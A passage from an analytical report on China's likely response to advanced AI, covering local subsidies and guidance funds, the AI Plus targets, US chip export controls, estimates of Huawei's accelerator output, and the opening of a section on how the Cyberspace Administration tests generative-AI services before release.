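| Beijing | 40% on Chinese-made chips, 30% on foreign ones | Measures of July 2026 to promote AI agents |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% | A planned $13 billion state fund; 1 million yuan for making a model open-source |
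| Shanghai | 80% of training fees | Free housing and start-up premises in one development area |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups | A programme for start-ups that build agents; housing subsidies |

**The national computing network.** In 2022 the NDRC launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan for eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Companies on the crowded east coast send work to the west, where land and electricity are cheap. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. In the 2026 Five-Year Plan, Beijing promised to extend the network so it could send work to data centres with spare capacity, as Kendra Schaefer explains in DigiChina's forum.

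**State laboratories and pilot zones.** Zhejiang Lab is a typical public-private laboratory. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set it up in 2017. The science ministry designates pilot zones, where local governments try out AI policies and uses. The cost of both the laboratories and the zones is hard to establish because several levels of government fund them.

**Procurement and tax.** Government departments bought goods and services worth about 3.5 trillion yuan in 2022, and state-owned enterprises bought more than ten times as much. Official figures don't show how much of this was AI. Standards that the State Council issued in September 2025 give domestic goods a 20 per cent price advantage in government tenders. Companies can deduct twice what they spend on research from their taxable income. DiPippo and colleagues estimate that China's tax support was worth more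 than 32 per cent of a company's research spending in 2023, compared with an average of 15 per cent in rich countries and 3 per cent in the United States.

Some of these channels have been shrinking. Government procurement fell from 4.1 per cent of GDP in 2016 to 2.5 per cent in 2024, and tax breaks for listed non-financial companies fell from about 367 billion yuan in 2022 to 308 billion in 2025. DiPippo and colleagues find that Beijing, short of revenue, now relies less on spending and more on telling banks, funds and state companies what to support. This spreads the cost and makes it harder to measure. RAND's 2025 list of tools is still accurate, but the state now uses them in different proportions.

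### What the AI Plus targets measure

The AI Plus programme of August 2025 gives all these tools a common purpose. In translation, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices", which include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Readers often mistake these figures for the share of the Chinese economy that AI will run, and American Affairs attaches the first to the "deep integration" of AI with six fields (science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and global cooperation). That integration is a separate aim with no number attached. The State Council promised only that by 2035 China would have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent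 economy and smart society".

The State Council did not explain how officials should calculate the penetration rate. It could be the share of people who own such a device, the share of devices sold in a year, or the share of companies using an agent, and these would give very different results. On a generous definition, China could come close to 90 per cent just because people replace their old phones, even if no factory became more productive. One sign of real use is that ByteDance's Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, equal to more than a quarter of China's population, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

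Singer (2025) argues in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that the plan will not work as stated. He compares it with Internet Plus, under which Beijing signalled what it wanted, and local governments and private investors supplied the money. During that period, investors created an average of 238 new funds a year, and Chinese companies' share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. In early 2025, by contrast, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier, and in the second quarter it was only $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Local governments had too much debt to make up the difference. Singer adds that mobile payments and food delivery already worked when investors put large sums into them, whereas AI needs months or years of development before a hospital can rely on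 it.

Singer's evidence on funding is out of date. Beijing's city government says AI companies there raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30 per cent of the national total, which implies roughly 300 billion yuan, or more than $40 billion, for the whole country. His figure and this one may not cover the same kinds of financing, but the increase is too large for a difference in definitions to explain. Singer's point about hospitals still holds, because much of the new money has gone to a few famous laboratories and does little to help a clinic integrate a model with its record system. He is therefore probably right if the targets mean a transformed economy, though China may well meet them if they mean phones and chatbots.

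### From the State Council to a district of Beijing

China's policy on AI agents shows how a national aim becomes local work. In August 2025 the State Council set its penetration targets and encouraged companies to use agents in finance, law, transport and other services. In January 2026 MIIT and its partner ministries published more specific goals for manufacturing. By 2027 they wanted 1,000 industrial agents, 500 demonstration projects, 1,000 companies for others to copy, and three to five general-purpose AI models in wide use in manufacturing, according to CSET's translation.

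The ministries left the details to local officials. Shenzhen started its programme for agent start-ups in the spring. On 23 July the city of Beijing issued its own measures, which cover technology, applications, industry and the wider ecosystem, and told each district to identify a priority. Eleven months after the policy appeared in a national plan, it had become a task on which a mayor could judge a district chief.

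Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in fields that the central government has named, so the State Council did not need to order each district to act. When one city finds a policy that seems to work, others copy it and offer more. Compute vouchers spread this way. The NDRC encouraged them in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong and Henan now issue them.

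### Speed, waste and involution

The same incentives explain why China builds so quickly and wastes so much. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west, has no leading AI company, but it has a mild climate, cheap hydroelectric power and now more than 50 data centres. In one development zone, the power company built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines to supply them. An American project of that size could wait years for permits and a grid connection. Yet American Affairs calculates that the province's total computing power equals that of only about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis.

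Other places built data centres without Guizhou's advantages or enough customers. In the western provinces that offer cheap power, data centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, according to a 2025 report cited in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Much of the computing capacity China had paid for stood idle while the country was short of advanced chips. This idle capacity does less to ease the shortage than its size suggests, because scattered clusters of older chips are little use for training a large model.

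Guidance funds have similar problems. Local funds usually have to invest in their own area, even if the best companies are elsewhere. More than half of them have used contracts that make a start-up buy back its shares if it misses a revenue or listing target, so the investment works like a loan. They typically last six or seven years, about half as long as many advanced technology companies need.

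In July 2025 Xi warned against this duplication by asking whether every province needed AI, computing power and electric vehicles. People's Daily presented his question as a call to modernise prudently instead of borrowing for short-term results. In January 2026 four ministries issued trial rules that list which investments guidance funds may and may not make, and require annual evaluations. DiPippo and colleagues say it is too early to know whether the rules are improving investment, and that local officials carried out earlier reforms unevenly. Xi's warning also conflicts with the way he rewards officials, because a mayor who leaves AI to other provinces avoids waste but has no results to show when seeking promotion.

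Companies compete just as hard. The Chinese term for this is 内卷 ("involution"), competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gains. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made permanent a 75 per cent price cut on its V4-Pro model. Rivals also poach each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. Customers benefit, but a company that sells its model for almost nothing has less to spend on the next one.

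Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive China's AI rise as much as the state does, and that Washington is wrong to treat it as the product of a plan. American Affairs describes a system in which the centre coordinates infrastructure and standards and makes provinces compete within them. Lin's account better explains the price wars and poaching between companies, since no official is known to have ordered ByteDance to give up its margins. His third example, competition between provinces, fits American Affairs' account better. Lin notes that Anhui province cited regional competition, not national strategy, as the reason for its AI investments. But the Party created that competition by tying officials' careers to local results, which explains why so many cities are willing to fund AI companies.

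The balance may be shifting towards the centre. In May 2026 a Beijing city fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile invested in Moonshot. China Daily called the investments one of the clearest signs that state investors were "consolidating around a select group" of AI champions. Supporting four or five favourites is still industrial policy, because they continue to compete, but it would leave less room for an unknown start-up to become the next DeepSeek.

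### Does Chinese industrial policy work?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares government and private venture capital funds in China. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to invest in companies that government funds had already backed, especially when the fund came from the company's home town. This suggests that local officials know things about local companies that distant investors don't. But private investors may also have assumed that a company with state backing would win contracts and stay out of trouble, which would make it a safer investment without making it a better company.

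Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), used large language models to read about 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. The models recorded which industry each policy favoured or restrained and with what tools, and the economists matched the results with company data. They could then trace how policies passed down from the centre and spread between regions. Among the downsides, they found that support often went to unsuitable places and that whole industries built too much capacity. The method covers far more policies than a human team could read, but it relies on what officials announced, which may differ from what they spent.

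International Monetary Fund economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao (2025) estimate that China's cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries add up to about 4 per cent of GDP a year. Using an economic model, they also estimate that these policies lower the country's overall productivity by about 1.2 per cent by drawing workers and capital away from better uses. This estimate covers all industrial policy, of which AI is a small part, and a model of this kind can miss skills and suppliers whose benefits appear only years later.

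Findings on guidance funds are also mixed. One study of 1,849 funds, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found that by 2021 only 26 per cent had raised their target capital and only about a third had made any investment. But the first national semiconductor fund reported a return of 125 per cent on its investments in listed firms between 2014 and 2019. Research on electric cars found that guidance funds eased companies' capital shortages and increased their innovation.

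These findings are compatible, because a policy can produce strong companies and still cost the country more than it gains. A government that thinks AI will determine its economic future might accept a productivity loss of around 1 per cent. None of the studies shows whether public money moved China's best models closer to the frontier, and DeepSeek operated for years without it.

### Publishing the weights

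Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, which suits a policy of spreading AI use because users pay no licence fee. According to Luong's count, based on Epoch AI's data, the number of open Chinese models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the number of open American models grew from 213 to 622. By the end of 2025, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

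Luong describes two feedback loops. In the first, laboratories and outside developers improve one another's models, so each new one starts from a better base. DeepSeek, for instance, used a Qwen model to make a small reasoning model that it says can outperform one of OpenAI's. In the second, factories and robots using cheap open models produce data that developers can't collect from the internet, which improves the next models. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects products through high-definition cameras. The system reduced equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saves more than 1 million yuan a year.

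The evidence for the first loop is much stronger. A factory that downloads a model does not need to send its data back to the developer, and may prefer to hide it from competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered", and Luong lists strict data laws among the obstacles. The government is trying to help with a national register of public data and rules that let companies record data as an asset. Until companies share more data, using AI in factories will make it more useful to the factories' owners but do little to improve the best general models.

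The state encourages openness but did not start it. The State Council asked universities to give students credit for open-source work, and Hangzhou pays its 1 million yuan reward, although it offers five times as much for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry. Companies also have a commercial reason to give their models away, which is to attract users and then sell them cloud services and support. A laboratory that no longer needed the publicity might keep its best model closed, as Alibaba sometimes has. The government may also restrict the release of the strongest models abroad.

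### What the model predicts

The industrial-policy model predicts no sudden change in policy. Beijing began supporting the use of AI years before AGI seemed close, and under this model it would respond to better systems with larger funds, new targets and another round of local plans. A leader could approve all of this without believing in superintelligence. The model would be wrong if an American breakthrough led Beijing to close rival laboratories or take chips away from provinces.

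Hao Chen, a political economist at Harvard, expects China's humanoid robot industry to follow the path of solar panels and electric cars if engineers solve the remaining technical problems. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he says several companies have already made more than 1,000 robots each, and he predicts falling prices, too many factories and a surge of exports that angers trading partners. He thinks any correction would probably come as a political signal from the top, at a time outsiders would struggle to predict.

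The model predicts AI governance rules that companies can tolerate. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how leaders see China's technology and economy. If this continues, Beijing would relax its rules when the United States was ahead or China's economy was weak, and tighten them when it felt confident. This would be dangerous with advanced AI, because the government would be most lenient when Chinese companies were rushing to catch up with very powerful systems.

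The main objection is that adoption and frontier research help each other, so Beijing may be in a race to AGI without calling it one. Users bring in revenue and show developers where their models fail, and stronger models make new uses possible. Chen, who argues that adoption matters most, agrees that the two reinforce each other and says a model that understood the physical world would transform robotics. The AI Plus document calls for new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters as well as smart appliances. If AGI comes from steadily improving existing products, a government could help build it while aiming only for economic growth.

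The policy might lead where the objection says, but a deliberate race would divide scarce resources differently. Officials in a race would send the best chips to the laboratory most likely to win. Under industrial policy, they spread support across many companies and cities. So far the vouchers, the half-empty data centres and Hangzhou's larger rewards for factory products fit industrial policy better.

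## Chip supply as the limit on any response

Under the chip-constraint view, a country's stock of advanced chips determines how large an AI model its laboratories can train and how many copies they can run, whatever its leaders want. If Xi decided that AGI was two years away, he could move money and people within weeks, but China's factories would not make many more chips that year. Subsidised computing and a pooled national project both change who gets to use the chips, but people who hold this view think the total supply matters more.

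### What an AI chip needs

An accelerator is a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. Analysts usually count accelerators in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The method ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate how well Chinese chips perform.

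Epoch AI describes the two main parts of an accelerator in a study of Huawei's chips. The logic die is the silicon that does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, holds data and feeds it to the logic die very quickly. If the memory is too slow, the logic die sits idle. Memory speed matters most when a model is generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly.

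Factories print logic dies onto silicon discs called wafers. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the secret Shenzhen project is trying to copy them. China can't buy these machines, so SMIC has to pass each wafer through older ones several times, which costs more and spoils more dies. Its most advanced process in mass production belongs to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre class (smaller numbers mean newer generations) and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million.

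Huawei's best accelerator of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, computes about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT. The gap in memory speed is smaller. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT will cost half as much as a B300. At that price, the two chips would provide the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 would provide more than three times as much computing speed per dollar. Huawei's chips therefore compete better at running models than at training them.

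### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced AI chips. The limits depended partly on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

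BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a new test, "performance density", which compares a chip's computing power with its size. It also restricted more chipmaking tools and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the first controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back the country's chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had already bought roughly 13 million stacks by then, and they used them to make accelerators for the next two years.

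BIS published two more rules in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited chip exports to much of the world. As guests explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, it was partly a response to Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May without enforcing it. The other rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required factories that make and package chips for others to presume that an advanced logic chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise. In 2024, Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

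American policy then changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rules, giving it slow calculation but fast memory. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. In July officials told Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. It suspended the rule for a year in November after trade talks with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

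In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, and BIS eased its licensing policy the next month. The H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It also contains a type of HBM that American companies may not sell to China separately.

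### Why Beijing turned chips away

The Chinese government was not concerned only with scarcity, or it would have bought every H20 and H200 it could get. The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending that month, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though American restrictions covered most of that period. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money.

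The H200 met similar resistance. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January 2026 that they would not let it in, but the government approved a limited number of purchases later that month. Nvidia has since said its share of the Chinese market is zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Beijing had several reasons to refuse the H200s. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei, and it is risky to build a national industry on a supplier whose government changes its mind twice in four months. Officials may also have believed their own warnings about back doors. Refusing did less harm than it seems, because the leading laboratories could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad. Still, a leadership that expected AI to settle its rivalry with America within two or three years would probably have taken the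 H200s and worried about Huawei later, so industrial policy explains the refusals better than a race to AGI does.

### The rule on renting

In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of restricted chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance was among the top customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centres in a few years.

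*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, so the threshold is low. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

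The rule exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or posts, and BIS will consider licences case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it.

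### How many accelerators China can make

To estimate domestic output, analysts count usable logic dies and usable memory stacks separately. The smaller supply sets the limit:

finished accelerators = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

Factories also lose some accelerators when they package the parts together.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerator has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each and, in its smaller version, four HBM stacks. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's accelerators use up to 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Each wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of this size. Larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw. If 70 per cent of SMIC's small phone chips work, as Epoch AI supposes in an illustration, about 35 per cent of the 950DT's dies would. That leaves about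 50 good dies per wafer, enough for 25 accelerators, so 240,000 wafers would supply 6 million accelerators a year.

Memory limits production much more than logic dies do. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC can supply Huawei with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 240,000 of these accelerators in 2026. The logic dies would be enough for 25 times as many.

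Huawei will make far more than 240,000 accelerators in total because it has other sources of memory. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026.

| Memory | Huawei accelerator | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |
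| **Total** | | **1.5 million** |

These chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The stockpile should run out this year. The smuggling figure is the least certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

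Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's most advanced stacks work, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK hynix. If none of the Chinese HBM arrived in time, Huawei's total would fall to about 1.26 million.

Other analysts think logic dies are the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's production lines a more immediate constraint than chip design. Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis expects 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and calls its forecast conservative, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold to 100,000, which implies a starting point of 20,000.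 Phone chips take some of these wafers. Cambricon, a smaller designer, needs more wafers from SMIC to reach its target of 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

Both sides can be right. Even 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators on the yields above, several times what Chinese HBM allows. But that is not far above the 1.07 million 950-series chips Huawei is likely to make, and a company without Huawei's influence could easily run out of wafers before it ran out of memory. Switching to ordinary memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR, moves the shortage from memory makers to SMIC.

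Epoch AI expects CXMT to expand quickly. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

China makes AI chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s a year, less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's output alone, and Huawei accounts for roughly 80 per cent of that domestic production. China's share of the world's computing power, now about 11.5 per cent, will fall unless it imports or rents many more foreign chips.

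### Turning a chip gap into a time gap

Suppose a rival at the frontier has *R* times as much computing power as a follower, and the rival's computing power grows *g*-fold each year. The follower's lag is the time the rival took to grow *R*-fold, which is ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a fivefold gap and fivefold annual growth, the lag is one year.

| Rival's advantage | Lag if computing power triples each year | Lag if it grows fivefold |
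|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 17 months |
| 25 times | 35 months | 24 months |

Data centres can be used to check the formula. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so *R* is about 14. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes *g* about 3.3 and gives a lag of 27 months. Horinger has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and the largest site in the world had about 80,000 in August 2024, 27 months earlier.

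The lag is a little shorter for whole countries. Dean forecasts that in 2026 the United States will have about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If computing power triples each year, China is about 22 months behind.

Chinese models are much closer than that. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had put the best open-weight models only about three months behind the best models of any kind. Many of the leading open models were Chinese, so the estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. By Z.ai's own account, its model matched Claude Mythos, which would imply a lag of only four months in cybersecurity.

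The discrepancy is large, because the formula would predict a seven-month lag if American developers had only two or three times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

### Why Chinese models do better than their chips

Rented chips probably explain a good part of the difference. Graylin and colleagues found in Shanghai that Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwells in South-East Asia. A count of the chips inside China leaves out this computing power, and usually smuggled chips too.

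Chinese laboratories have also learned to get more out of the chips they have. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them with less computing power. But American laboratories can read the same papers and apply the methods to more chips, so published efficiency gains don't close the gap for long. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can spare a follower some of the work of discovery.

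Benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is. A laboratory that is behind knows which tests matter and can prepare for them, and scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. Benchmarks also measure how well one copy of a model performs, while a chip shortage mostly limits how many copies a laboratory can run, so a laboratory seven months behind on tests could be two years behind in the number of customers it can serve.

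Chinese laboratory heads have been open about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At the January 2026 summit of laboratory leaders, Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American companies could devote enormous computing power to the next generation of research, while his team used most of its computing power to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

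According to Graylin and colleagues, people at the laboratories said by July that they had learned to manage scarcity. They still put Huawei's chips about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100". Adapting a model to these chips also takes engineers' time. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's accelerators, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

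China has since made some progress with its own chips. DeepSeek designed its V4 model of April 2026 to run on Huawei's chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, one of several claims Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If so, Chinese chips can train very large models, though probably at a higher cost. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

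### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Supporters of the controls can point to compromises at almost every step of Huawei's production that it would not have made if it could buy what Nvidia buys. Huawei shrank its logic dies, probably because SMIC spoils too many large ones. It put slower memory in half of its 2026 accelerators because it could not get enough HBM. Its Atlas 950 system links thousands of weak chips, compared with 72 strong ones in Nvidia's system, and can't give distant chips the same fast connections as neighbouring ones.

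Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to grow by 60 per cent this year, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The controls also push investment towards methods they don't cover. Huawei plans to stack logic dies, and China can still buy most of the bonding machines needed to do this. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. However, Huawei does not plan to use stacking in an accelerator until 2030.

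The controls may also have encouraged open models. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in order to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The timing suggests a link, but interest in language models was also growing quickly worldwide in those years, and an increase in copying does not show that a country is building a competitive AI industry.

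Much of China's drive for self-reliance would have happened even without the controls. China set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before they began. CXMT earned 132 billion yuan (almost $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because global memory prices rose, and it can spend that money on HBM whatever Washington does. But without the controls, Chinese laboratories would have bought far more Nvidia chips, and Beijing would have found it harder to justify its campaign against foreign chips.

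I think the controls have slowed China so far but will matter less in the 2030s. Graylin similarly judges that they do real damage, but that further tightening achieves less now that Chinese companies have organised themselves around the shortage. How much the controls limit China's response to advanced AI therefore depends on when it arrives. If it arrives before 2030, Chinese factories will not have caught up, and the controls will have worked when they mattered most. If it arrives in 2036, the United States may face a rival that no longer needs its chips.

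### Would an intelligence explosion make chips matter more?

In an intelligence explosion, a laboratory's research staff would grow with the number of copies of its AI it could run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, which is 21 times as much as Horinger has. If two laboratories had equally good models and these amounts of computing power, one could run 21 times as many AI researchers as the other. Both would also need chips for their experiments.

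A short lag would also become more serious. If progress sped up fivefold, a laboratory seven months behind would trail by almost three years of progress at today's pace. It could not close that gap by building a chip factory, because a factory takes years to complete.

The argument is weaker if most of the gains come from better algorithms. A new algorithm can make every existing chip more useful, and stealing or rediscovering one is much cheaper than building a factory, so a country with few chips might stay close to the leader by copying its algorithms. Much depends on whether AI researchers would first run out of ideas or of computing power to test them, and nobody has seen an automated laboratory large enough to tell. But testing ideas already takes a lot of computing power, so I expect chips to matter more in an intelligence explosion than they do now.

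### What the model predicts

The model predicts that Beijing will respond more to chip shortages than to AI breakthroughs. New American rules and failures at Chinese factories should prompt faster action than a new OpenAI release. China's options should widen in the late 2020s as its memory makers expand, so leaders who came to believe in AGI in 2027 would still have to wait for chips.

Chinese companies would compete at home for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, and the state would increasingly decide who gets them. Companies would favour AI models that need less computing power to run, and would look for computing power in countries that Washington has not yet restricted. The most useful test will come in 2027, when Chinese laboratories should fall further behind if rented chips are what has kept them close and BIS enforces its new rule. If the gap stays at about seven months, chip supply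 limits them less than the model implies.

In any negotiation over AI governance, China's main demand would be access to chips. Chinese contacts told Graylin that asking for access to TSMC was more realistic than asking for the most advanced lithography machines. Under this model, a chip shortage would probably also hurt safety work. Several people at Chinese laboratories said that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing, although these people had an obvious interest in persuading Americans to sell them more chips.

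## Government testing before a model is released

Chinese companies must already pass official tests before offering a chatbot to the public. Under the pre-release testing model, Beijing would respond to advanced AI mainly by extending this procedure. Regulators would add tests and take longer over them, so powerful systems would reach the public late or go only to approved customers. Officials would act whenever a company wanted to release a system, whatever the leadership believed about AGI. Companies that officials trust and that can afford to prepare for the tests would have an advantage.

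### How a company files a model

Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company must assess the security of a public generative-AI service and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if it could influence public opinion or help to mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover almost any general chatbot. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed usually needs only a local registration.

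A filing has four steps:

1. The company tests its own model and training data and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves through a test account.
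4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the case, may run further tests, and adds the service to a public list if it passes.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the pass marks. It published its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 text.

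| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
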